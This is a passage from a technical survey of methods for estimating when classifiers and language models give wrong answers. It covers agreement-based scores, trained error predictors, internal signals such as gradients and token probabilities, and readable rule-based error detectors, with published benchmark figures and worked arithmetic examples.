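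Agreement between answers is evidence of correctness only if wrong answers tend to differ from one another, and it can fail completely on hard questions. Hayes and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B 700 difficult questions ten times each, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.476, slightly worse than guessing. Forty answers per question gave 0.477. The same code reached 0.740 on TriviaQA, a set of short general-knowledge questions, so a programming error is unlikely. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on hard questions was 0.489. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the model may repeat the same long, wrong argument every time, and that an entailment model trained on pairs of short sentences may be unable to compare answers several paragraphs long.

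### Combining the signals in a formula

Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, treat such signals as inputs to an error predictor. They use six tests:

- ask the same question repeatedly
- paraphrase the prompt by translating it into French and back
- reorder sentences that contain names
- repeat one of those sentences several times
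- delete common words such as "the" and "to"
- split a long answer in two and check whether the parts contradict each other

Each of the first five tests produces five answers and two features: the number of distinct meanings among the answers and their average overlap in wording. The sixth test adds an eleventh feature, the highest probability of a contradiction. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability.

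Suppose the sum is −2 + 4 × overlap − 0.5 × number of groups, where the weights are invented. If the paraphrased prompts produce one group of answers with an overlap of 0.9, the sum is 1.1 and the probability of a correct answer is 0.75. If they produce four groups with an overlap of 0.3, the sum is −2.8 and the probability is about 0.06.

Pedapati and colleagues trained the regression on 1,000 labelled questions from each dataset. The table compares its AUROC with that of the best of seven existing scores.

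| Questions | Llama 2, best existing score | Llama 2, regression | GPT-4, best existing score | GPT-4, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| SQuAD | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| CoQA | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Natural Questions | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The improvement was between 0.09 and 0.14 for Llama 2 but only 0.02 to 0.05 for GPT-4, the strongest model in the test. Computing the existing scores from the same number of answers hardly changed them, so the gain doesn't come from the extra calls alone. Part of the gain probably comes from the labels, which the existing scores did not use. With 250 labelled questions instead of 1,000, the regression's AUROC fell by at most 0.07. On summaries written by BART, an older and smaller model, its AUROC was only 0.57.

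The labels are rough, because an answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped with the reference answer's by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. "Lake Tanganyika" would pass when the reference is "Lake Victoria", because half the words match. Results were similar when GPT-4 judged the summaries instead, but Pedapati and colleagues do not report that check for the questions in the table.

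All six language models date from 2023 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to how well the method would work today. The general approach and one further result matter more.

### Does one estimator work for several language models?

Pedapati and colleagues noticed that the same features tended to matter for different language models on the same dataset, so they trained the regression on one model's answers and applied it to another's. Across the 48 pairings on the four sets of questions, AUROC was on average only about 0.02 lower than for a regression trained on the second model's own answers. The largest drop was 0.08, from Llama 2 to Flan-UL2 on CoQA.

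This is useful when a company replaces its language model and has no marked answers from the new one. But Pedapati and colleagues did not test transfer from one dataset to another, and they expect it to be harder. In SQuAD, each question comes with a passage, and the most important feature was whether the answer stayed the same when the passage's sentences were reordered, which can't be checked in TriviaQA because it has no passages.

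The transfer tests also measured only ranking, and a good ranking does not guarantee accurate probabilities. Hayes and colleagues found that their own neural network estimator was poorly calibrated after transfer. On four unfamiliar language models, its probabilities differed from the observed accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. Recalibrating on 100 labelled answers reduced the gap to between 6 and 8 points, depending on the method.

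### Learning from similar past questions

In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (August 2026), Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem also use the model's record on similar questions to estimate reliability. They argue that any responsible user tests a language model on labelled questions before relying on it, so the data for training an estimator already exist.

They divide those questions into a training set and a reference set. For each new question, a separate network finds the 20 most similar questions in the reference set. This gives 44 features, which are whether the model got each of the 20 right, how similar each one is to the new question, and the average and spread of both. They also add stated confidence and several measures of agreement. This applies the local fit principle again, but uses the neighbours as inputs to a trained model instead of as the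 score itself.

The full method needs 21 answers per question: the one the user will receive and 20 random ones for measuring agreement. A reduced version needs only one answer, its stated confidence and the 20 neighbours. Mbacke and colleagues tried logistic regression and a random forest as the classifier. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-4.1, and its last column gives the reduced version's AUROC with the better of the two classifiers.

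| Questions | Stated confidence | Best agreement score | Logistic regression | Random forest | One answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.764 | 0.770 | 0.747 |
| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.747 | 0.774 | 0.735 |
| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.903 | 0.906 | 0.894 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.780 | 0.779 | 0.667 |

Agreement was a weaker signal than stated confidence on the multiple-choice tests CommonsenseQA and SciQ, but a much stronger one on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. A combined estimator can be used without knowing in advance which signal will work.

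Mbacke and colleagues repeated the test with two smaller versions of GPT-4.1 and with Llama 4 Maverick, across 15 combinations of model and dataset. The full method's AUROC was on average about 0.03 higher than that of the best existing score, and was lower in only one combination, by 0.004. These figures slightly overstate the method's performance because they use the better of two classifiers each time. On SciQ with Llama 4 Maverick, the reported AUROC is 0.857, but the two classifiers averaged 0.817 and 0.842, both below the 0.853 for stated confidence.

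The random forest beat logistic regression in ten combinations, lost in four and tied in one. The average difference was only 0.004 and the largest was 0.027. All four losses were on SimpleQA, the smallest dataset, perhaps because logistic regression is simpler and needs fewer cases. For most of these tasks, using logistic regression instead of the random forest would reduce performance only slightly.

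The neighbours seem to contribute less than the repeated answers. In the one-answer version, they improved AUROC over stated confidence by an average of about 0.015 for the three GPT-4.1 models. They may still be worth including, since looking them up takes very little compute compared with generating 20 more answers.

The method also improved calibration. GPT-4.1's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 32 percentage points on Natural Questions and SimpleQA, and the estimator reduced the gap to 3 and 4 points. However, rescaling the stated confidence with one constant did as well or better on every dataset except SimpleQA, where it left a gap of 18 points.

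The main practical drawback is that each task needs its own trained classifier. The datasets contained between 4,326 and 10,000 questions. A hospital that had marked thousands of answers about drug interactions would have to start again for questions about billing. The reference set also has to include questions similar to the new ones.

### Scoring the question before the answer exists

An estimator that reads only the prompt needs the least computation, because the language model does not have to generate anything. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) presents one called MetaUE. A ready-made network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and a small trained network turns those into a score. A company could use the score to send hard questions directly to a stronger model or a person.

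On questions about news articles, MetaUE's AUROC for Qwen3.5-4B was 0.717, compared with 0.761 for semantic entropy, which requires several complete answers. MetaUE was less successful for Gemma 4. Two versions with other ready-made networks reached only about 0.56 on the same questions. By default, MetaUE learns to predict a score calculated from the language model's internal values, which closed services do not provide. Zhu and colleagues also trained it on whether the answers were correct, which worked best and requires no internal access, but does require labels.

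Unlike a fixed classifier, most of these services can answer the same prompt correctly one time and wrongly the next, and an estimator that reads only the prompt must give both answers the same score. To measure how much reading the answer helps, Hayes and colleagues used 397 questions that some language models got right and others got wrong. Within a single question, an estimator that ignores the answers can do no better than 0.5, while theirs, which reads both the question and the answer, averaged 0.726.

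### Tests on models released in 2026

Hayes and colleagues built an error predictor, also called Pinocchio, that is itself a language model. It takes the question and the answer, plus the names of the benchmark and the language model if they are available, and returns a probability that the answer is correct. It needs only one answer. They trained it on 32,419 marked answers from seven language models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3. On new questions, its AUROC for those four was between 0.85 and 0.86. For GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the training, it was 0.80 on 380 answers.

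They compared Pinocchio with simpler signals on 1,953 answers from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5. Pinocchio scored 0.863, stated confidence 0.610, answer length 0.566, and a logistic regression on those two features 0.649. Asking GPT-5-mini to judge the answers gave only 0.532, so a second model is not necessarily a good judge. They did not repeat this comparison on the newer models, and Mbacke and colleagues did not test any of those models. So there is good evidence that an opaque estimator can rank answers from recent models, but these studies do not establish how well an estimator with a short list of named features would do.

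Pinocchio's AUROC of 0.863 also overstates how well it separates correct from incorrect answers within one task. The test pools 20 benchmarks, on which accuracy ranges from 17% to 88%, so an estimator can score well partly by recognising which benchmark a question comes from. Without the names of the benchmark and the language model, the AUROC fell to 0.813. Within individual benchmarks it averaged 0.793, ranging from 0.958 on LiveBench to 0.557 on the version of Humanity's Last Exam with images. A hospital that asks one kind of question should expect an AUROC closer to the one for a similar benchmark.

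### Can a person read these estimators?

Pinocchio gives a probability but no reason for it. Hayes and colleagues tested one obvious explanation for its probabilities, that it reacts to words such as "maybe" and "I think". Removing or adding such words changed the AUROC by less than 0.02, so Pinocchio must rely mainly on something else, which a user can't identify by reading the network.

Pedapati and colleagues call their logistic regression interpretable, and its last step is easy to follow. With the invented weights above, a reader can see that the probability fell from 0.75 to 0.06 because the answers split into four groups and shared fewer words. But the number of groups comes from an entailment model, and the paraphrases come from a translation model. If a translation loses a crucial fact, the answer may rightly change, and the score will fall even though the original answer was right.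 Pedapati and colleagues checked for changes in meaning and found that over 99% of the altered prompts followed from the originals. But they used the same entailment model for this check, and a prompt that has lost a fact still follows from the complete one, so it would pass the check.

Some features are easier for a user to inspect than others. The repeated answers are text, so a doctor can read five of them and see whether they recommend the same dose. The doctor can also read the 20 similar questions and judge whether they are comparable, even though a network selected them. But the doctor has nothing to inspect behind a stated confidence of "82%", because the number comes from the same opaque model whose answer is in doubt. It therefore matters more that a person can check each feature against something readable than that there are few features.

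A feature's weight can also be a poor guide to its importance. Pedapati and colleagues rank features by the size of their weights, and overlap in wording comes first in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. But overlap ranges from 0 to 1, while the number of groups can range from 1 to 5, so overlap needs a larger weight to have the same effect unless someone rescales the features first. Several features also measure nearly the same thing, so the regression can shift weight from one to another without changing its predictions much. Mbacke and colleagues' estimator has more than four times as many features, and its random forest version has no single set of weights to read.

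A feature can accurately describe how the language model behaved without explaining why an answer is wrong. A doctor who reads "The answer changed when the sentences were reordered" has a reason to check the answer, but still doesn't know which statement is false or which fact the model lacked.

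## How much is lost by not looking inside the model?

An outside estimator should be compared with the classifier's own confidence and with methods that use gradients, hidden layers or token probabilities. For image classifiers, the class scores seem to contain most of the useful information about errors. For language models, token probabilities often help, but other internal signals are less dependable.

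### How often does plain confidence win?

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that separate research fields had been working on the same problem without comparing their methods. They tested these methods on the same six image collections. The tests covered ordinary images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes, and classes absent from training. They scored each method by its selective risk averaged over all cut-offs, so lower is better.

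No method beat simple confidence, the highest class probability, across the whole range of tests. The table compares it with one alternative, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an image's representation is inside the network. The base classifier is a vision transformer, a type of neural network.

| Test | Highest class probability | Distance in hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
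| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, new varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, unknown classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| Wildlife, ordinary images | 8.6% | 18.8% |

Confidence had the lower risk in all twelve tests that used only known classes, but the distance had the lower risk in at least seven of the eleven tests with unknown classes. Reading the hidden layer therefore helped mainly with unknown classes. ConfidNet, which also reads a hidden layer, halved the average risk on ordinary cancer slides but more than doubled it on wildlife photographs.

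Most of the rival methods in this benchmark read the network's internals or changed its training, so it provides little evidence about outside estimators. But it is strong evidence that access to the internals doesn't guarantee better error detection. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* also warns that how well a method detects unfamiliar images is a poor guide to how well it detects errors. Outside estimators have done better on tabular data, where Risk Advisor usually beat the classifier's own confidence.

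Some published results in which other methods beat confidence may be due to rounding. When a network's probability for an answer is very close to 1, the computer may round it to exactly 1, which creates ties between predictions. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.95 from confidence with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.69 with 16-bit numbers. A closed service that rounds its probabilities to two decimal places could cause the same problem, so it is worth asking for unrounded scores.

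### Does altering the input reveal more?

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether checking how stable a prediction is under small changes to the input adds information beyond the model's confidence. They made six mild changes to each image, including a small rotation, added noise and JPEG compression. Their score combines the share of altered versions that kept the same predicted label with the average change in confidence.

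In every family of models, the score was worse than the highest class probability at detecting errors on clean images. For convolutional networks with fixed pretrained layers, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. A user who sees only the predicted labels can measure only label changes, and these alone were close to useless among high-confidence predictions.

Kalita and Singh prove that an alteration can change the label only if

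gap between the two highest raw class scores ≤ √2 × size of the change in the raw scores.

Suppose the raw scores are 5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", a gap of 3. Lowering "cat" by 1.5 and raising "dog" by 1.5 makes them equal. That change has size √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1, and no smaller change could alter the label. A changed label therefore mostly indicates that the gap was small, which the class scores already show. Among predictions with similar gaps, the size of the change had an AUROC of only 0.515 for detecting errors.

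The check is more useful when the confidence is misleading. Kalita and Singh also altered images to fool the networks. Their score separated these images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence, which tended to be higher for the attacked images. The score also helped with noisy images, but that improvement did not carry over to kinds of shift missing from the data used to fit the detector.

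In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) offer a similar explanation for why hidden layers often add little. Many measurements of these layers show how clearly an image belongs to one class rather than another, which confidence already reflects. This may be why Gogulapati gained nothing from adding such a distance. Shin and Kim instead remove the main patterns from the representation and measure how typical the image is of its class in what remains. Adding this measurement to confidence matched or improved the result in 382 of 385 tests on shifted data, with larger gains where confidence was weaker. Looking inside the model can therefore help, but the count includes ties, so it doesn't show how much.

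### What do gradients add?

Schulam and Saria's resampling uncertainty estimation uses two quantities from inside the model to avoid retraining it on many samples of its data, which would be slow. The *gradient* for a training case measures how the loss on that case would change with each parameter. The *Hessian* is a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the total loss curves around the current parameters. Where it curves sharply, the parameters can change only a little before the model fits the data noticeably worse.

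1. Calculate the gradient gᵢ for each training case i, and the Hessian H for the total loss.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the training cases, allowing repeats. Let wᵢ be the number of times case i appears.
3. Estimate the parameters that this sample would have produced: θ* = θ − H⁻¹ Σ (wᵢ − 1)gᵢ, where θ stands for the current parameters.
4. Use θ* to predict the new case.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 and take the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty score.

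Suppose a model predicts the same number for everyone, and the training outcomes are 1, 2 and 6. The best fit is their average, 3. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradients are 2, 1 and −3, and H is 3. Suppose a new sample leaves out the 1 and includes the 6 twice. The sum then subtracts the gradient for the 1 and adds the gradient for the extra 6, which gives −2 − 3 = −5. The new parameter is 3 + 5/3 ≈ 4.67, which is exactly the average of 2, 6 and 6. For a neural network, the formula gives only an approximation.

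Schulam and Saria tested the method on eight regression datasets with a small neural network. It detected large errors better than three alternatives on most datasets, though no method had an AUROC above 0.56 on the power-plant data. Only one of the alternatives, an estimate of data density, works without looking inside the model. The tests did not include trust scores or error predictors, so they don't show that gradients beat a good outside estimator. They also don't show how well the method detects a classifier's errors.

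The computation can be very large because the Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a million parameters, it has a trillion entries. Schulam and Saria suggest ways to avoid storing it but leave testing them to future work.

*Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues, 2021) presents the method as model-agnostic because it does not require a particular network design or special training procedure. But it does require the model's parameters and the gradients for its training cases, which a closed service does not provide. An ordinary decision tree has no such gradients, because its predictions jump at each split instead of changing smoothly. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) correctly lists the method as post-hoc, but a post-hoc method is not necessarily model-agnostic.

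### Do token probabilities help with language models?

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, compared scores based only on text with scores that also use token probabilities. They generated 20 answers per question. One text-only score estimates how many different meanings the answers have, counting two partly similar answers as fewer than two meanings. The table shows the accuracy of the answers kept for Llama 2, averaged over all rejection rates.

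| Questions | Random rejection | Text only | Semantic entropy with token probabilities | Model's judgement of its own answers | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2% | 93.1% | 94.0% | 82.5% | 96.5% |
| CoQA | 78.7% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 79.9% | 96.9% |
| Natural Questions | 44.1% | 63.6% | 62.4% | 44.3% | 77.6% |

The text-only score was about one percentage point worse than semantic entropy on TriviaQA and about one point better on the other two datasets. The model's judgement of its own answers also used token probabilities, but did much worse. In these early tests, a user who could pay for 20 answers lost almost nothing by not having token probabilities.

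*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer advantage for estimators that use token probabilities. The comparison covered 46 estimators on all 12 combinations of four tasks and three open models. The two estimators with the best balance of accuracy and consistency both used token probabilities, and one also compared several answers.

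Access to hidden states was less useful. Two estimators measured how unusual an answer's internal representation was, and they ranked among the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that false answers need not look unusual inside the model, because the same model produced them. A very simple outside signal sometimes did better than all the estimators. When Llama 2 13B answered from supplied documents, longer answers were more likely to contain unsupported claims, and counting tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the best estimator.

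These three models date from 2023, so the advantage of token probabilities could be quite different on current models. Outside researchers can't measure it for models whose owners return only text. Companies could offer the limited "gray-box" access that *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, returning token probabilities without revealing the model's weights. That might remove much of the disadvantage.

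Another approach is to train an open model to imitate the closed one and use the imitation to estimate uncertainty. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports an average AUROC improvement of 18.2% over the strongest black-box methods. That comparison does not show how closely the imitation matches the closed model's token probabilities. Wang and Zhang found that combining several outside signals, which doesn't require an imitation, also worked well under most conditions.

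### How wrong could the model be without changing its answer?

Robustness quantification measures how far the classifier's learned probabilities could be from the truth before its answer would change. The simplest version, the global measure, is r = Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the difference between the joint probabilities of the two most likely classes. A joint probability is the chance that a class and a particular set of features occur together.

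Suppose the classifier gives each of two patients a 90% chance of being healthy and a 10% chance of being ill. The first patient's combination of features occurs in one patient in 100, and the second's in one in 100,000. Then Δ is (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.01 = 0.008 for the first and (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.00001 = 0.000008 for the second. The classifier is equally confident in both predictions, but the second is about a thousand times less robust. The global measure therefore responds to both ambiguity and novelty.

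Only a *generative* classifier, which models how features and classes occur together, provides these joint probabilities. The local measure alters the classifier's parameters, such as the probability of a symptom given a disease, so it needs access to them. The simplest uncertainty measure needs only the class probabilities. Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty requires training more classifiers on resampled data. Detavernier and De Bock used ten.

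Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, compared the two approaches on 14 datasets with naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent within each class. Neither was clearly better, and a weighted average of the two approaches' rankings was usually the best or a close second. In a 2026 comparison, they added generative forests, which are related to random forests. Of the eight measures compared, the local measure was the best on six datasets with naive Bayes and on seven with generative forests.

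Their published results also show how much the local measure improves on the highest class probability alone. The last column gives the change in the accuracy of kept predictions, averaged over all rejection rates.

| Classifier and training data | Datasets where the local measure was better | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, ordinary data | 8 of 14 | −0.7 points |
| Naive Bayes, 50 cases with corrupted features | 12 of 14 | +1.3 points |
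| Generative forests, ordinary data | 12 of 14 | +4.9 points |

Access to the parameters therefore helped with generative forests, but with naive Bayes it helped on average only when the training data were poor. All of these tests used small tables with discrete features, so they provide little evidence about image networks. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) gives a general way to calculate the measure, but only for generative classifiers. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (De Bock and Lassance, 2026) introduces a measure for models that predict classes without modelling the features, such as most neural networks.

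### Shifted data, shared blind spots and updated models

An estimator trained on past cases can fail on new kinds of data for the same reason the classifier does. The guarantees on selective risk and conformal sets also stop holding on such data. Measures designed for unfamiliar data may not solve the problem. Jaeger and colleagues expected a measure of epistemic uncertainty to do better under shift than a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, but it did not. This result is a reason to be cautious when an estimator such as Risk Advisor attributes a likely error to one type of uncertainty or the other.

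A novelty detector can also reject cases that the classifier gets right. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears and is shown an ape of a breed missing from its training data. If the classifier correctly answers "ape", rejecting the picture only creates unnecessary work. Researchers who test whether a detector recognises unfamiliar pictures would count that rejection as a success, so they should instead test whether it catches the classifier's errors.

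Estimators can also miss errors that the base model makes consistently. Lin and colleagues warn that their scores may miss false facts that a language model learned from its training text, since the model may repeat them in every answer. Kalita and Singh found a similar problem with retinal scans, where many wrong predictions stayed the same after mild changes to the image. This was partly because the class proportions differed between the training and test data. Correcting for this difference removed about 40% of the gap between the classifier's accuracy and its consistency.

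Mistakes in the labels are harder to detect. If hospital records repeatedly list a faint tumour as healthy tissue, the classifier can learn that mistake, and an error predictor trained on the same records will learn to treat the classifier's answer as correct. Reading the classifier's gradients would not help. The hospital needs evidence from another source, such as later biopsies.

Updating the base classifier can also make an error predictor out of date, even if the update improves accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, users set aside 200 predictions that included 70 of the 100 errors. Suppose an update corrects 60 of those 70 errors but introduces 40 new ones among the 800 predictions that users keep. The classifier's overall error rate falls from 10% to 8%. But if the error predictor still sets aside the same cases, 70 of the 800 kept predictions are wrong. That is a rate of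 8.75%, compared with an expected 8% if users set cases aside at random.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. The closest test is probably by Agnimo and colleagues, who checked whether the best estimators for one language model were also the best for another. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.71 and 0.66 on two tasks but only 0.34 and 0.30 on the other two. The rankings agreed even less when the task changed and the model stayed the same, with averages between 0.09 and 0.13. Users should therefore test the estimator again on new labelled cases after an update or a change of task.

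### What judges the estimator?

If an estimator can fail, users need a way to judge its reliability too, and a third model can provide one. *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance* (Elder, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) uses a second model to estimate a base classifier's accuracy on a batch of unlabelled cases, and a third to estimate how far that accuracy estimate might be wrong. For example, the second model might estimate that the classifier gets 85% of this month's loan applications right, and the third might add a margin of four percentage points.

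The third model needs examples of accuracy estimates that were wrong. Elder and colleagues created them by simulating changes in the data. They split each dataset into two groups according to one feature, such as age, then varied how much each group contributed to the training data and to the new batch. At one extreme, the classifier trained on only one group and predicted the other. Because the simulated batches had known labels, the researchers could measure the error in each accuracy estimate.

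They used 15 tabular datasets, training the third model on 14 and testing it on the one left out. They penalised intervals for being too narrow or too wide. For the main type of second model, the third model's average penalty was 1.33, compared with 1.77 for the best simpler method. In a second test, they created more realistic changes by removing groups of similar cases, and the penalties were 0.97 and 1.15. Giving every batch an interval of the same width, chosen from simulated changes, led to penalties of 1.83 in the first test and 1.16 in the second, so the third model's advantage was moderate in the second test.

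This method gives an interval for a whole batch, not for one prediction. An estimate of 85% accuracy, plus or minus four points, doesn't show which loan decisions are wrong. The simulations changed only the mix of cases, not the relationship between features and classes. If a recession makes people with the same income and savings more likely to default, a batch of unlabelled applications may look normal. The tests also covered only logistic regression and random forests, so the results may not apply to image or language models.

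The interval has a clear meaning, but the third model, which produces it, is hard to understand. That model combines ten boosted-tree models and uses 76 features, some of which come from inside the second model. It can also fail, and adding a fourth model would leave the same problem.

New labelled cases are a better stopping point than another estimate because a hospital can use them to compare predictions with outcomes. It could regularly choose some predictions at random and have specialists confirm the diagnoses. Geifman and El-Yaniv's binomial bound then gives an upper limit on the true error rate among the predictions that the estimator accepted. The sample must include accepted predictions, because checking only the rejected ones would not reveal the errors that the estimator missed.

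## Can the estimator be readable by construction?

A *readable estimator* is one whose computation a person can follow. Its main attraction is that people can find mistakes in it by reading it as well as by testing it. If a rule withholds every prediction for patients over 80, a doctor can object to it before anyone collects new labelled cases. Most readable estimators use either explicit rules about when the classifier fails or comparisons with past cases that the user can look up.

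### Error detection rules

Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023), in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, developed rules for neural networks that work out from a GPS track how somebody is travelling. Each rule has this form:

If the classifier predicts class A, and at least one of the conditions C₁, C₂, … holds, treat the prediction as an error.

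A rule for "bus" might withhold the prediction if the vehicle went faster than 120 km/h. People supply a list of candidate conditions, and an algorithm uses labelled cases to select some of them for each class. The aim is to raise *precision*, the share of "bus" predictions that are correct. Withholding predictions can lower but never raise *recall*, the share of actual bus trips that the classifier labels "bus", so users set a limit, ε, on how far recall may fall.

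Suppose the classifier predicts "bus" 1,000 times and is right 800 times, and the data contain 1,000 actual bus trips. Precision and recall are both 80%. With ε = 0.05, the rule may withhold at most 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 correct predictions. There are three candidate conditions:

| Condition | Wrong predictions withheld | Correct predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Stops are far from any bus stop | 90 | 30 |
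| Top speed is over 120 km/h | 60 | 10 |
| A second classifier disagrees | 120 | 70 |

The algorithm rules out the second classifier, because 70 is over the limit. It picks the bus-stop condition next, because that catches more errors than the speed condition. It then adds the speed condition too. The two conditions overlap, and together they withhold 130 wrong predictions and 38 correct ones, which is within the limit. That leaves 832 "bus" predictions, of which 762 are correct. Precision rises to 91.6% and recall falls to 76.2%.

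Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, derive the exact change in precision. Let P be the original precision, s the share of "bus" predictions that a rule withholds, and c the share of those that are wrong. Then

change in precision = s/(1 − s) × (c − (1 − P)).

In the example, s = 0.168, c = 130/168 ≈ 0.774 and 1 − P = 0.2, so the change is about 0.116. The derivation does not assume that the conditions are independent of each other or of the errors.

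By the formula, a condition raises precision exactly when the predictions that meet it are wrong more often than "bus" predictions in general. Here, a condition with 30% errors would raise precision, even though 70% of the predictions it withheld would be correct. "Error" in such a rule therefore means only "more likely to be wrong than usual". Readers of the rule also need to know c, and 1 − c can serve as the reliability score for the predictions it withholds.

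### Why correcting an error is harder than detecting it

Xi and colleagues also learn rules that replace a withheld label with a different one. Suppose 60 of the 168 withheld trips were by car and the rest were by train, by bicycle, on foot or actually by bus. Relabelling all 168 as "car" would be right only 36% of the time. If the classifier's existing "car" predictions are 80% correct, adding the new ones would lower that figure. Shakarian and colleagues prove that relabelling cannot raise the precision of the new class unless the new labels are right more often than the existing predictions of that class.

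They illustrate detection with a classifier that gives each car a make and a country. If it returns both "Toyota" and "US", and the label scheme allows Toyotas only under "Japan", at least one label must be wrong. A contradiction like this should remain a sign of error even when the pictures change, whereas a speed limit learned in one city might not work in another. But the contradiction doesn't show which label is wrong. The example rule withholds "Toyota", although the classifier may have got the make right and the country wrong.

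### Results on GPS tracks

Xi and colleagues used two kinds of condition in their experiments. One kind checked whether the speed was above a threshold based on the training data. The other kind came from extra classifiers, each of which recognised only one of the five classes (walking, cycling, bus, driving and train). The table gives the results for three neural networks.

| Network | Share of errors caught | Share of flagged predictions that were wrong | F1 |
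|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 98.2% | 98.7% | 0.984 |
| LRCN | 78.0% | 99.6% | 0.875 |
| LRCN with attention | 94.1% | 99.9% | 0.969 |

These figures are very high, but the correction results give some reason for caution. The rules left the CNN's accuracy unchanged at 75.5% and improved the other two networks by just over one percentage point each. If the detection rules had worked as well on those data as in the table, replacing each flagged label with one of the other four at random would have raised the CNN's accuracy by nearly six points. The correction algorithm may have been too cautious, but few users should expect to catch 98% of errors.

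The rules were more useful when the test data contained new classes. Xi and colleagues trained the networks without any walking or driving tracks, then tested them on data that included both. Rules learned from the same incomplete data raised accuracy by 6.4% to 8.5%, without access to the networks' internals.

An analyst can easily check the speed condition, since a track labelled "walking" that reaches 60 km/h must be wrong. The condition "the bus-only network disagrees" is much less informative, because the analyst can't tell why its output differs. Conditions based on other models' outputs are common, and appear in all three applications of these rules that Shakarian and colleagues review.

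### Rules for a language model's equations

In *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models*, Yang, Cornelio and colleagues (2025) used conditions that are easier to read. A small language model, Phi-3, turned each word problem into equations for a computer to solve. The conditions were based on counts of features such as equations and additions, and on how much ten answers to the same problem varied. When a condition held, GPT-4o received the problem, the first set of equations and a description of the suspected fault, such as too many equations.

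They compared the rules with a simpler check of whether the equations had a solution. Equations without a solution count as wrong, so this check should produce no false alarms. The table shows how many problems each method sent to GPT-4o and the final accuracy on two collections, DRAW-1K (algebra) and GSM-8K (school arithmetic).

| Method | DRAW-1K, sent on | DRAW-1K, accuracy | GSM-8K, sent on | GSM-8K, accuracy |
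|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 alone | 0% | 75.2% | 0% | 52.2% |
| Solvability check | 13% | 86.1% | 21% | 69.5% |
| Rules | 28% | 83.5% | 31% | 70.2% |
| Both | 36% | 85.7% | 43% | 74.4% |
| Everything sent on | 100% | 91.6% | 100% | 84.4% |

On DRAW-1K, the solvability check alone gave slightly better accuracy than combining it with the rules, with about a third as many calls to GPT-4o. The rules had an F1 of 0.36 for detecting errors, lower than the 0.40 from flagging every answer. The published rates imply that about a third of the answers the rules flagged were wrong, compared with a quarter of all answers. On GSM-8K, adding the rules to the solvability check raised accuracy by about five points but doubled the number of calls. The language models are now old, and the larger ones were already close to the maximum accuracy on these problems.

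One likely reason for the weak result is that the number of equations mostly reflects how hard a problem is, so correct solutions to hard problems also have many equations. The list of possible faults includes both answers that are too varied and answers that are too uniform. A missing solution, by contrast, is a defect in the answer itself. Yang and colleagues did find that specific feedback helped GPT-4o a little. Without it, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 83.7% on DRAW-1K and from 74.4% to 73.2% on GSM-8K.

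### Rules that describe past errors

In *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022) learned rules to help developers understand a model's mistakes. One of the models they studied was ViLBERT, which answers questions about pictures. They described each case by the words in the question, the objects another network detected in the picture, an automatic caption and broader categories for the words. A rule learner then searched for combinations of these features where the model was wrong at least 60% of the time.

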